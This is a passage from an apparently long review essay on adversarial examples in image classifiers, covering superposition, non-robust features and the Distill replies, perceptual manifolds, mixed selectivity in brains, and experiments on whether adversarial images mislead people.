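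They also tried the reverse experiment, training new networks on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial examples. This adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. Among the networks they examined in detail, those with ordinary training had about twice as much average overlap between features as the robust ones. But robust networks were often harder to fool than expected from their remaining superposition, so the amount of superposition doesn't fully explain vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are less vulnerable than others.

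Stevinson and colleagues used a small classification task, which is closer to naming the animal in a photo than reconstructing a list of numbers is. Each input consists of several blocks of numbers, one per category, and the correct category is the one whose block has the largest total. The network first compresses the input to *m* numbers and then computes a score for each of *k* categories. When *k* is larger than *m*, the categories' directions must overlap. After every attack, the experimenters could check the totals to see whether the correct answer had changed. They counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct answer did not.

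The best attack on this network has a simple formula. Let *W* be the matrix that compresses the input, and let *w*ₐ and *w*ᵦ be the directions for the original category and the attacker's target. A change δ to the input alters the target's lead over the original category by (*w*ᵦ − *w*ₐ) · *W*δ. For a given length of δ, this is largest when

$$\delta \;\propto\; W^{\top}(w_b - w_a).$$

The block for a category unrelated to either of the two still changes if that category's direction overlaps with *w*ᵦ − *w*ₐ.

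Projected gradient descent found nearly the same changes as the formula. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 for 6 categories in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. They agree mostly because the network is linear, so these figures are not strong evidence for superposition. The formula is the gradient of the target's lead, and projected gradient descent follows gradients, so the two would agree closely even if no features overlapped.

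The experiments that varied the overlap are better evidence. When *m* equalled *k*, the network learned orthogonal directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Packing more categories into each dimension made networks easier to fool. Robust accuracy was 11.1% with 8 categories in 2 dimensions and 87.2% with 10 categories in 5 dimensions. The number of categories is nearly the same in both, so it can't explain the difference, though the network with 5 dimensions also has more parameters.

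Stevinson and colleagues then used the same task to study transfer. They trained pairs of networks from different random starting points and tested the attacks computed for one on the other. When the input numbers were independent, different networks arranged the categories differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When categories tended to appear in pairs, 33% transferred. When the data placed all the categories in a ring, with neighbours often active together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% of attacks transferred. Attacks seem to transfer when the training data push networks towards the same arrangement of features. This lends some support to Goodfellow and colleagues' suggestion that models trained on one task end up with similar weights.

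### Superposition and attacks in image classifiers

Nobody knows the complete list of features in a full-size image classifier, so researchers estimate it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a long list of candidate features, using only a few at a time. Gorton and Lewis applied this method to versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. For the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because a layer that represents fewer features should be easier to reconstruct.

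This evidence is indirect, because robust training could have made the activity simpler in some other way. Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of one, but Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested the alternatives. There was also no way to change superposition in ResNet-18 and see whether its robustness changed too. Another result fits Gorton and Lewis's account. At the network's last stage, an ordinary picture activated about 126 of the autoencoder's features, and a picture altered by projected gradient descent activated about 351. But a picture altered by a one-step attack activated only about 128, so attacks do not always spread over many features.

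Another way of counting gives a more complicated answer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also use sparse autoencoders, but weight each feature by its share of the total activity, *p*ᵢ. The effective number of features is

$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

If four features each have a quarter of the activity, *F* is 4. If one has 97% and the others 1% each, *F* is about 1.2. Dividing *F* by the number of units gives a measure of superposition.

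If superposition causes the vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce the effective number of features everywhere. Bereska and colleagues found that it did so only sometimes. The number fell by up to 60% on ten-category tasks but as much as doubled on two-category tasks. Small networks tended to lose features and large ones to gain them. In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the deepest layers had up to four times more.

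Robust networks therefore don't always have less superposition, at least on this measure. Interference could still be harmful, because the count doesn't measure how much the features overlap, and a network could add features while arranging them so that their interference does less harm. Bereska and colleagues also warn that the count depends on the autoencoder, so it is better for comparing similar networks than for estimating the true number of features. Gorton and Lewis used ImageNet networks and a different measure, which may be why the two sets of ResNet-18 results differ in direction.

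Stevinson and colleagues avoided autoencoders by looking only at the last layer, where each category has a known direction. They trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the scores and varied its width. For each attack, they compared two things across the categories that were neither the original nor the target: how far the altered pixels pushed each category's score, and how far the overlaps in the last layer predicted it should move. These are the results for CIFAR-10, with attacks of at most 2/255:

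| Width of the narrow layer | Correlation between predicted and actual effects | Accuracy, unaltered images (%) | Accuracy, attacked images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1 | 13.8 |

When the layer is narrow, overlap between the categories largely determines which scores an attack changes. For example, the attack that makes the network classify the truck as a car also lowers the horse score and raises the ship score. This happens even though the network has twelve layers of processing between the pixels and the scores.

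The last column, however, is evidence against a simple version of the theory. A width of 10 gives each of the ten categories its own dimension, and in the toy task this eliminated successful attacks. In the image classifier, accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, and most of that reflects better accuracy in general. The narrowest network kept about 20% of its correct answers under attack, and the widest about 15%. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity, since accuracy on corrupted images rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the layer widened. By the same figures, removing most of the overlap in the last layer left the classifier about as easy to fool as before.

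Superposition in earlier layers could still be responsible, and nobody has yet removed it there. The experiments support Stevinson and colleagues' conclusion that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but has not been shown to be necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change, and in a large classifier that may be a weakness other than superposition, such as reliance on patterns in the data that do predict the label.

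### Overlapping codes in brains

In people and monkeys, neurons represent information jointly. Neuroscientists say a neuron has mixed selectivity when it responds to a combination of things, such as the colour of an object and the rule of the current task. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* explains that the weights of this mixture differ from cell to cell, which spreads information over the whole population. Most of this research concerns the prefrontal cortex, but *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* describes neurons that encode both colour and form in the visual areas V1, V2 and V4.

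The amount of mixing varies between neurons and between brain areas, and it changes with experience. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* found neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex that responded only to number or only to the decision, alongside others that combined them. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*, found more mixing in the prefrontal cortex than in the posterior parietal cortex. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* found that neurons began with random mixtures and moved towards fewer, more orderly ones as the animals learned a task over several days. The orderly code helped the animals apply the rule to new stimuli.

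Mixed selectivity is a different property from superposition, as Shi and colleagues stress, so finding it in brains does not show that they have superposition or the weakness that comes with it. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, whereas mixing can give a brain more dimensions to work with. Suppose one neuron signals whether an object is red and another whether it is round. No weighted sum of the two, with a single threshold, can pick out objects that are both red and round or neither. Adding a third neuron that fires only for red, round objects makes this possible. *Neural population coding* describes this as the main benefit of nonlinear mixing, since later brain areas can then extract complicated information with simple sums.

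*The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* states that mixing allows one population of neurons to code several variables with little interference between them. But Shi and colleagues discuss a 2015 analysis by Orhan and Ma in which certain kinds of mixing made the separate stimuli harder to recover, and did more damage than halving the strength of the neurons' responses. We therefore can't tell how vulnerable a code is just from knowing that a neuron responds to two things.

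In a sparse code, only a few elements out of many are active for any one input. Whether such a code protects against adversarial attack depends on how many features have to share the available neurons. If each important feature had its own neuron and few fired at once, an attacker would find little overlap to exploit. But sparsity also makes superposition possible. In Gorton and Lewis's networks, rarer features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability.

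For brains, the answer is uncertain and probably differs between areas. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) notes that codes spread over whole populations are common in the control of movement but less common in visual areas, and suggests that the brain balances shared codes with dedicated ones. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) points to neurons with very similar preferences across individuals and species, from cells in V1 to cells that respond to faces. This consistency suggests that some prominent features have their own neurons. The same paper leaves open whether sparse, overlapping directions describe brain activity well.

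Distributed coding cannot be what protects people if human visual codes overlap as much as networks' codes do. If human codes overlap less, that might help to explain human robustness, but the protection would come from less distributed coding, which is close to the opposite of the original claim.

Stevinson and colleagues' transfer results suggest a third possibility, that the human visual system arranges its features differently from any network. Images that fool a network would then mostly leave people unaffected, even if human vision had a similar weakness. In the transfer tests, attacks computed for one network failed 95% of the time on another that had arranged the same categories differently, although both were easy to fool with attacks of their own. To test whether this explanation holds for people, researchers need images designed to fool brains, and the closest they have come is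 attacking models fitted to the responses of monkey neurons.

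## Image patterns that predict the label but that people do not use

A training label gives the right answer but not the evidence for it. When a photograph is labeled "dog", the network can lower its loss by responding to the ears and tail, to grass in the background, or to a faint pattern in the pixels that is more common in photographs of dogs. Ordinary supervised training does not favor any of these over the others. Networks might therefore be easy to fool because they rely on real regularities that people never use. This explanation is compatible with superposition, but it attributes the vulnerability to what the features are rather than to how they overlap.

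### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave this explanation an exact form. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over all images is zero and its variance is 1. Suppose there are two categories, with the label *y* equal to +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst perturbation the attacker may make:

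$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\ \text{allowed}} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the category of ordinary images, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong category on average. In *Malevolent Machine Learning*, an article in Communications of the ACM, Ilyas contrasts a floppy ear, which still indicates a dog after small changes to its pixels, with a very faint pattern that also indicates the category but is easy to hide or replace.

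Relying on a faint pattern can be the best strategy for a learner trained only for accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues studied this in a problem where each category's measurements follow a bell curve. In a small example of the same kind, suppose a shape measurement averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a typical variation of 1. A faint pattern averages only +0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, but its typical variation is 0.05. The most accurate rule weights each measurement by its average for dogs divided by the square of its variation, which gives shape a weight of 1 and the pattern a weight of 40. A typical dog then scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5.

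This rule gets about 1.3% of ordinary animals wrong, while a rule based on shape alone gets 16% wrong. If an attacker can change each measurement by up to 0.2, the typical dog's score falls by 0.2 + 8 = 8.2, to −3.2. The first rule then gets about 92% of attacked animals wrong, while the shape rule gets only 21% wrong. Resisting this attack therefore means giving up some accuracy on ordinary animals.

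### Two altered training sets

If networks are vulnerable because they use non-robust features, removing those features from the training images should make an ordinarily trained network harder to fool. Nobody can list the features, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained, or robust, network to remove them. For each CIFAR-10 photograph, they picked another photograph at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps so that it produced nearly the same activity as the original in the robust network's last internal layer. They gave the adjusted image the original's label. Since the random photograph was chosen without regard to that label, any feature the robust network ignored should no longer predict it.

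They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they made another set with an ordinary network as the filter. All the networks took the same test on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, with these results in per cent:

| Training | Unaltered images | Attacked, ε = 0.25 | Attacked, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original photographs | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
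| Ordinary, on images filtered by an ordinary network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, on images filtered by a robust network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Adversarial, on the original photographs | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |

The budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A budget of 0.25, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, allows a change of about 1/255 per colour value, and a budget of 0.5 allows about 2/255. Within these small budgets, changing only the training images made an ordinarily trained network much more robust. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps lowered its accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points.

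The better-known experiment did the opposite, leaving only non-robust features to learn. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training photograph slightly, with a budget of 0.5, until an ordinary network put it in a different category, then labelled it with that category. In one version the new category was the next on the list, so cats became "deer" and dogs became "frogs". In another it was chosen at random. The images looked almost identical to the originals, so the labels seemed wrong to people.

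A child who learned from the fixed version would call cats "deer" and get every ordinary photograph wrong. A new network trained only on that version classified 43.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. With random labels, the figure was 63.3%. For nine groups of animals from ImageNet, the figures were 64.4% with the fixed version and 87.9% with random labels.

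This is surprising because, in the fixed version, relying on the visible animal would always have given the wrong answer. The new network could learn the right answers only from what the attack had added. It learned something about real deer, for example, from the changes that had made the first network classify a cat as a deer. Those changes would not have helped it name new photographs if the attack had merely exploited accidents in the first network.

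The new network also learned some of the wrong names, giving the shifted label to 16.2% of the test photographs. A control shows that its correct answers came from the patterns the attack added. Ilyas and colleagues built another training set in the same way, but with a robust network, one whose answers rarely change when an image is altered slightly. A network trained on that set classified only 5.8% of the test photographs correctly and gave the shifted label to 65.5%. It had learned to call the visible animals by the wrong names, as a child would.

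The result also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar photographs should find the same useful patterns, so reversing a pattern should mislead all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed version. The designs that learned more from it were also fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples.

### Replies, and adversarial examples without useful features

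The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the altered images also carried traces of robust features. An attack towards "deer" may make a picture very slightly more deer-like in ways that people use too. When the labels are random, the visible animal gives no information about the label, so even a slight trace helps. Goh trained a simple classifier using only provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs after training on the random version, but only 6.81%, worse than guessing, after training on the fixed one. Robust features may therefore explain some of the 63.3% from the random version, but the 43.7% from the fixed version is hard to explain that way.

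*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unaltered. Wallace trained a network briefly, had it label the CIFAR-10 training photographs, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these mistakes classified 49.7% of test photographs correctly. Wallace's explanation is that the mistakes pass on what the first network had learned. In another test, Wallace used a network that could read digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on the clothing pictures with these labels then read 91% of real digits correctly.

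These results make it less surprising that a network can learn from labels that look wrong. But as Ilyas and colleagues pointed out, the network still needs useful features. If a half-trained network calls a horse on grass a "frog", its mistake contains the useful information that frogs are often in green places. In the fixed version of the altered set, such visible clues pointed to the wrong category, so the useful information had to come from the attack.

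The most damaging reply to a strong reading of the paper is *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, in which Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that carry almost no useful features. The attack pushed one network towards the wrong category while keeping ten similar networks on the right one. It fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, nearly as often as an ordinary attack (99.6%). But it produced the intended wrong answer from a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the ordinary attack. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-label experiment with these images, a network trained on them classified 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly and gave the shifted label to 75.9%.

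Nakkiran's ordinary attack in the same experiment produced 23.7% correct answers and 40.4% shifted ones. That attack limited how much any single colour value could change, while Ilyas and colleagues limited the total size of the change. So whether a network trained on conflicting evidence favours the faint patterns or the visible ones depends on the attack.

Nakkiran also produced adversarial examples using data that contain no fragile patterns. The images were entirely black or entirely white, apart from a little noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple rule can still tell black from white after changes of up to 0.9. A network trained until it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The network was robust after a single pass through the data, before it had memorised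 the wrong labels.

Nakkiran called the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because for every robust feature there is a fragile one that agrees with it on all real images. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) similarly showed that adding something useless and fragile to a robust feature can produce one that fits the definition. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that their experiments show more than the definition requires. If the attack had only reversed the useless part, a network trained on the fixed version would not have learned the correct labels.

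Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues also denied, in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), that they had claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features or that the data are the only cause. They had claimed that fixing accidental faults in networks would not be enough to remove adversarial examples, because networks would still use fragile patterns that help them predict the label. They added that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer to other networks and that training on them did not teach a network to classify ordinary images, which strengthens the link between transfer and useful features.

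### How often attacks use these features

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated which of the two possible kinds of adversarial example ordinary attacks produce. They used four extra networks, trained in the same way as the target but from different random starting points. If an attack on the target barely changes the average answer of the other four, the researchers count the example as an "adversarial bug". If it changes that answer about as much as substituting a real photograph from the other category would, they conclude that the attack altered a feature of the data.

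Many of the adversarial examples that weak attacks produced on an ordinary network were bugs, while stronger attacks mostly used non-robust features. The theory of non-robust features is therefore weakest at explaining the changes that people are least likely to see. The method assumes that similar networks rely on the same features. Crawford and colleagues expect most examples to lie between bugs and examples that use non-robust features.

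Adversarial examples built not to transfer were also easy to undo. When Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that they had used in training, 85.7% of these examples went back to their original label, while ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. A learner that sees an object from several slightly different positions might be protected against such bugs, but not against useful patterns that survive a change of view.

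Later tests weakened the evidence from the filtered training set. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment using attacks with changes of up to 8/255. Ordinary training on the filtered images gave a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They concluded that the filtered images still contain non-robust features. Filtering helps against very small changes, but it is far from a substitute for adversarial training.

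Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether non-robust features are useful in general. They made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and used each to train networks by supervised learning and by three self-supervised methods: matching altered views of an image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. With every method, networks trained on the robust images reached at least 79% of the accuracy that the same method achieved with ordinary photographs, but networks trained on the non-robust images reached as little as 31%. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts that suit one way of learning.

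That would matter for children, who mostly see things without labels. But the non-robust images came from a supervised network, so the test could easily miss faint patterns that networks trained by other methods use. Çağatan and colleagues' self-supervised networks, after all, were still easy to fool. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples rarely transferred between networks trained by different methods, which suggests that each method produces its own weaknesses.

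### How much a network's category takes in

The debate so far concerns images very close to a photograph. Salvatore and colleagues instead studied the whole set of images that a network confidently assigns to a category *c*, such as "cat". They call this set the category's perceptual manifold:

$$\mathrm{PM}_c = \{\,x : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\,\}$$

To sample this set, they start from random static, follow the gradient to raise the probability of "cat", and stop when it passes 90%. They repeat this for up to a million samples, then estimate the set's dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways its members differ.

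One of their two measures, the participation ratio, finds the perpendicular directions in which the samples vary and compares the variances λ in those directions:

$$d_{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Ten equal variances give a dimension of 10. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2, because one direction dominates.

The other measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only 3.5% farther in 20 dimensions, typically, because neighbours can lie in so many directions at almost the same distance. This measure needs enormous numbers of samples in high dimensions, so for networks it gives only a lower bound on the dimension.

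A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. For a network with ordinary training, each category had a participation ratio of about 3,060 and a nearest-neighbour estimate of at least 500. For real photographs in the same categories, the figures were about 10 and 20 respectively. On ImageNet, the categories of a network with ordinary training had a participation ratio of more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

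Salvatore and colleagues use geometry to connect this to adversarial examples. If a category is a flat set with *d* dimensions in a space of *D* dimensions, its squared distance from a random image is about (*D* − *d*)/6. Each dimension that the category lacks adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. For *D* = 3,072, this is about 510 when *d* is 10 and 2 when *d* is 3,060. In their fuller model, which limits the size of the category, the distance falls from about 500 to about 50. A category that extends in almost every direction is close to almost every image, including photographs of other things.

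The same pattern appeared in CLIP, among sampled images that scored at least 0.6, out of a maximum of 1, for their match with a phrase. "A photo of a bedroom" gave a participation ratio above 135,000. So did the meaningless string "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", and in both cases the samples looked like static. The high dimension therefore has little to do with the concept of a bedroom. The samples are also hard to compare with photographs, because a real photograph typically scores only about 0.3 with a simple phrase that describes it, and most photographs of bedrooms would fall below the 0.6 threshold.

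The theory predicts that more robust networks should have categories with fewer dimensions, and this held across 18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The most robust had an average participation ratio of about 250, still far above the figure for photographs. A network with a robust accuracy of 71% produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer from static, and its participation ratios for those categories were 80 to 140. But the relationship is loose, because a network with a robust accuracy of 43% still had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, almost as high as for a network with no robustness.

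The sampling method may account for part of the pattern. If a tiny change to random static is enough for a network to classify it as a cat, each sample is nearly identical to the static it started from, and static varies equally in all 3,072 directions. A high measured dimension then mostly reflects the network's sensitivity to small changes, which is the vulnerability the dimension is supposed to explain. None of the 18 networks was trained to have low-dimensional categories, so no experiment has yet shown that reducing the dimension causes robustness.

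### What people would accept as a cat

Salvatore and colleagues compared everything a network accepts with the photographs in a collection. They did not measure the human category, which includes much more than photographs. For example, people still see a cat in a picture with faint random noise added. In a small test in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026), five people correctly named 81% of CIFAR-10 photographs with noise that changed a typical colour value by about 11/255, compared with 85% of clean ones.

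Noise can change every colour value independently, so a cat photograph and all its acceptable noisy copies vary in all 3,072 directions. This undermines the nearest-neighbour comparison, because with enough noisy copies of each photograph, each copy's nearest neighbours would be other copies of the same photograph, and the estimate for the human category would rise far above 20.

The participation ratio hardly changes, because it gives little weight to directions with little variation. Suppose a typical colour value varies by a quarter of the full range from one cat photograph to another, and the participation ratio is 10. Adding noise as strong as Borji's would raise the ratio only to about 10.7, and invisible noise would raise it even less.

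Larger differences that people accept do affect the participation ratio. People would still say "cat" if a clear photograph of a cat filled a tenth of a 224-by-224-pixel picture and the rest were random static. If the cat part alone has a participation ratio of 20, the whole set of such pictures has one of about 3,300. The human figure therefore depends heavily on which acceptable pictures one includes, though even 3,300 is only a fortieth of the figure for the ordinary ImageNet network.

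The strongest evidence for a mismatch doesn't depend on either measure. Networks confidently call pure static a cat, and people don't.

### When the network still recognises the picture and people do not

Borji's main experiment, from July 2026, measures this mismatch starting from photographs. Borji reversed the usual attack, making a large change that preserves the network's answer:

$$\lVert x' - x\rVert_2 \ge \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') = y$$

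The program lowers the loss on the correct label, and whenever the image comes too close to the original, it pushes it back out to the minimum distance ε. For comparison, Borji made pictures with the same amount of random noise. The five people chose from the list of categories or answered "cannot tell". Their results on CIFAR-10, in per cent correct, were as follows:

| Size of the change (ε) | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
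|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, answer-preserving change | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| People, answer-preserving change | 85 | 88 | 63 | 37 | 9 | 8 |
| People, random noise | 85 | 81 | 50 | 44 | 8 | 5 |

At the two largest levels of change, people answered "cannot tell" about 80% of the time, while the network assigned almost 100% confidence to the original label. Each level had only 12 to 23 judgements of answer-preserving pictures, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop from 88% to 8% is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

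The network scored perfectly because Borji kept only images that it still classified correctly. The experiment shows that the network's category includes pictures that people can't recognise. People did about equally badly with random noise of the same size, so the experiment gives no evidence that these pictures are especially confusing to people.

With random noise, by contrast, people did better than the network. A second network classified 54% of the pictures correctly at noise size 2.5 and 20% at size 5, while people classified 81% and 50% correctly. A network's category therefore includes images that people reject and leaves out noisy photographs that people accept, so it is not simply a larger version of the human one. Counting dimensions doesn't reveal this difference.

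Other networks also often failed to recognise the answer-preserving pictures. On CIFAR-10, a second network got 48.5% right at the largest size. On ten ImageNet categories, a second network got only about 10% right at a moderate size and none at the largest. Judged by how poorly they transfer between networks, these pictures look more like Nakkiran's bugs than like shared features of the data. The attack removed texture much faster than edges. Even so, a vision transformer, a type of network that tends to rely more on shape, recognised fewer of the pictures than a second convolutional network did.

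Borji also found that adversarial training gave no protection. A network with 45% robust accuracy kept its original answer after every large change, as an undefended one did. This is consistent with Salvatore and colleagues' finding that the categories of a network with 43% robust accuracy were still full of unrecognisable images. However, people judged only pictures made for the undefended network. A large change that preserves a robust network's answer might leave the object visible, so the result doesn't show that the robust network's category is as far from the human one as the undefended network's is.

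### Learning, data or human sight as the standard

Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to fragile patterns in photographs that predict the label but that people don't use. They argue that a learner rewarded only for accuracy will use these patterns, and that this counts as a fault only because people don't. They therefore call adversarial examples a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon" and expect robust networks to need human preferences built into their training. Oscar Deniz, a computer scientist at the University of Castilla-La Mancha, disagreed in Communications of the ACM, placing the problem "in the current forms of machine learning".

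The data clearly contribute to a network's fragility, since the fixed-label experiment could not have worked without useful patterns in real photographs. But Nakkiran's black and white images had no such patterns, and the network still became fragile by memorising wrong labels. Useful patterns also cannot explain why a network classifies static as a cat, because its training photographs contain no static. Part of the reason may be that the standard formula divides 100% probability among the known categories, with no option for "cannot tell". The network could still spread that probability evenly, so its confidence needs a further explanation.

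I think it goes too far to call human sight an arbitrary standard. People made the labels by naming what they saw, so the network's task is to agree with people. An attack can reveal when a network reaches that agreement through different evidence, because it changes the evidence the network uses and leaves the evidence people use alone.

The reason people don't use the faint patterns matters for the comparison with children. The eye may fail to register them, or the brain may register them but give them little weight. Ilyas and colleagues didn't test people on their altered images, so their experiments don't show which explanation is right. If the brain registers some of the patterns, an image altered to fool a network could also influence people slightly, without changing the name they give the object.

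## Whether the same images mislead people

Most evidence that people resist adversarial examples comes from images computed to fool a network. Nobody can compute a person's gradient, so an experimenter can only show a picture, record the answer and try another. These studies therefore test the network with a white-box attack but test people only with a transferred one, which is usually weaker.

The definition of an adversarial example can also make people look more robust than they are. If the change had to be unnoticeable to people, or had to leave their answers the same, no image could be an adversarial example for people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues instead counted an answer as a mistake if it differed from the name people give the unaltered photograph. This works as long as the change is too small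 to turn the photograph into a picture of something else.

Researchers measure the size of a change in different ways, but one formula converts their figures to the typical change per colour value, in levels on the scale from 0 to 255:

$$s = 255 \times \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values, which run from 0 to 1, and *d* is the number of colour values. For a 224-by-224 colour photograph, √*d* is about 388, so a ‖δ‖₂ of 30 is a typical change of about 20 levels. If an experiment instead limits the largest change to any single value, the typical change cannot exceed that limit.

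### Images shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed and colleagues designed their attack to work on people too. They computed each perturbation against ten networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system. They also gave each network a first layer that blurred the picture towards its edges, roughly as the eye does, so the attack couldn't rely on detail that people would miss.

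Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of a high-contrast pattern to cut short the brain's processing. In each session, they chose between two answers, such as cat or dog, or spider or snake. The attack changed colour values by up to 32 levels, which is visible on a screen and four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

People made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on the originals. To check whether lower image quality alone explained this, Elsayed and colleagues also showed photographs with only the perturbation flipped upside down. Flipping keeps the perturbation the same size but breaks its alignment with the picture. The flipped version changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the aligned version succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more mistakes with the aligned version than with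 the flipped one, although the evidence was borderline for spiders and snakes.

The effect was small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of the same design, also with 38 people, in which the increase over the flipped control was between 4 and 9 percentage points. Some of that increase may arise simply because an aligned perturbation can cover the parts of an animal that people need to see, while a flipped one may miss them. Another 50 people, who could look at cats and dogs for as long as they liked, still got 13.5% of the aligned pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% of the flipped ones.

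Elsayed and colleagues also altered pictures for which both available answers were wrong. For example, they pushed a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog" and showed it to someone who had to answer "cat" or "dog". In all three pairs of categories, people picked the answer the attack aimed at more than half the time. Covering up parts of the aeroplane can't explain this, because it shouldn't make the aeroplane look more like a dog than a cat. This test used slightly larger changes, of up to 40 levels.

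### Guessing what a network would say

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to predict a network's mistakes. Across eight experiments, they told 1,800 people about a machine that names pictures and sometimes "gives surprising answers". In most of the experiments, they asked people to guess the machine's answer. Many of the pictures were patterns that look meaningless at first, such as an orange-yellow blob that a network confidently labels "bagel". When people chose between the network's label and one random alternative, they picked the network's label 74% of the time.

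Zhou and Firestone reported that 88% of people choosing from 48 labels agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that this figure counts people rather than answers. Someone guessing at random would match the network on about one of the 48 pictures, so two matches were enough to count as agreement. By the same method, about 45% of blindfolded people would count as agreeing with the network. On average, people chose the network's label for 10% of the pictures, compared with the 2% expected from guessing.

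Agreement with the network also depended heavily on the alternatives people were offered. When the other options were random, people chose the network's label for 49.8% of the pictures. Dujmović and colleagues then used alternatives that fitted the visible colours and shapes equally well. For a fluorescent orange curve that the network called a volcano, these included "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so with random options people had mostly been ruling out labels that plainly didn't fit.

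Even pictures that fooled at least nine out of ten networks were no more likely to mislead people. When people chose among competing labels, they agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance. For static-like images that Dujmović and colleagues made, agreement was at chance.

Zhou and Firestone had distinguished between looking like something and appearing to be that thing, which limits what any such agreement between people and classifiers can mean. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, and people can report the difference. An ordinary classifier can't, because it has to choose a label from its list. So a person who guesses "bagel" for an orange blob has noticed a resemblance, but probably hasn't mistaken the blob for a bagel.

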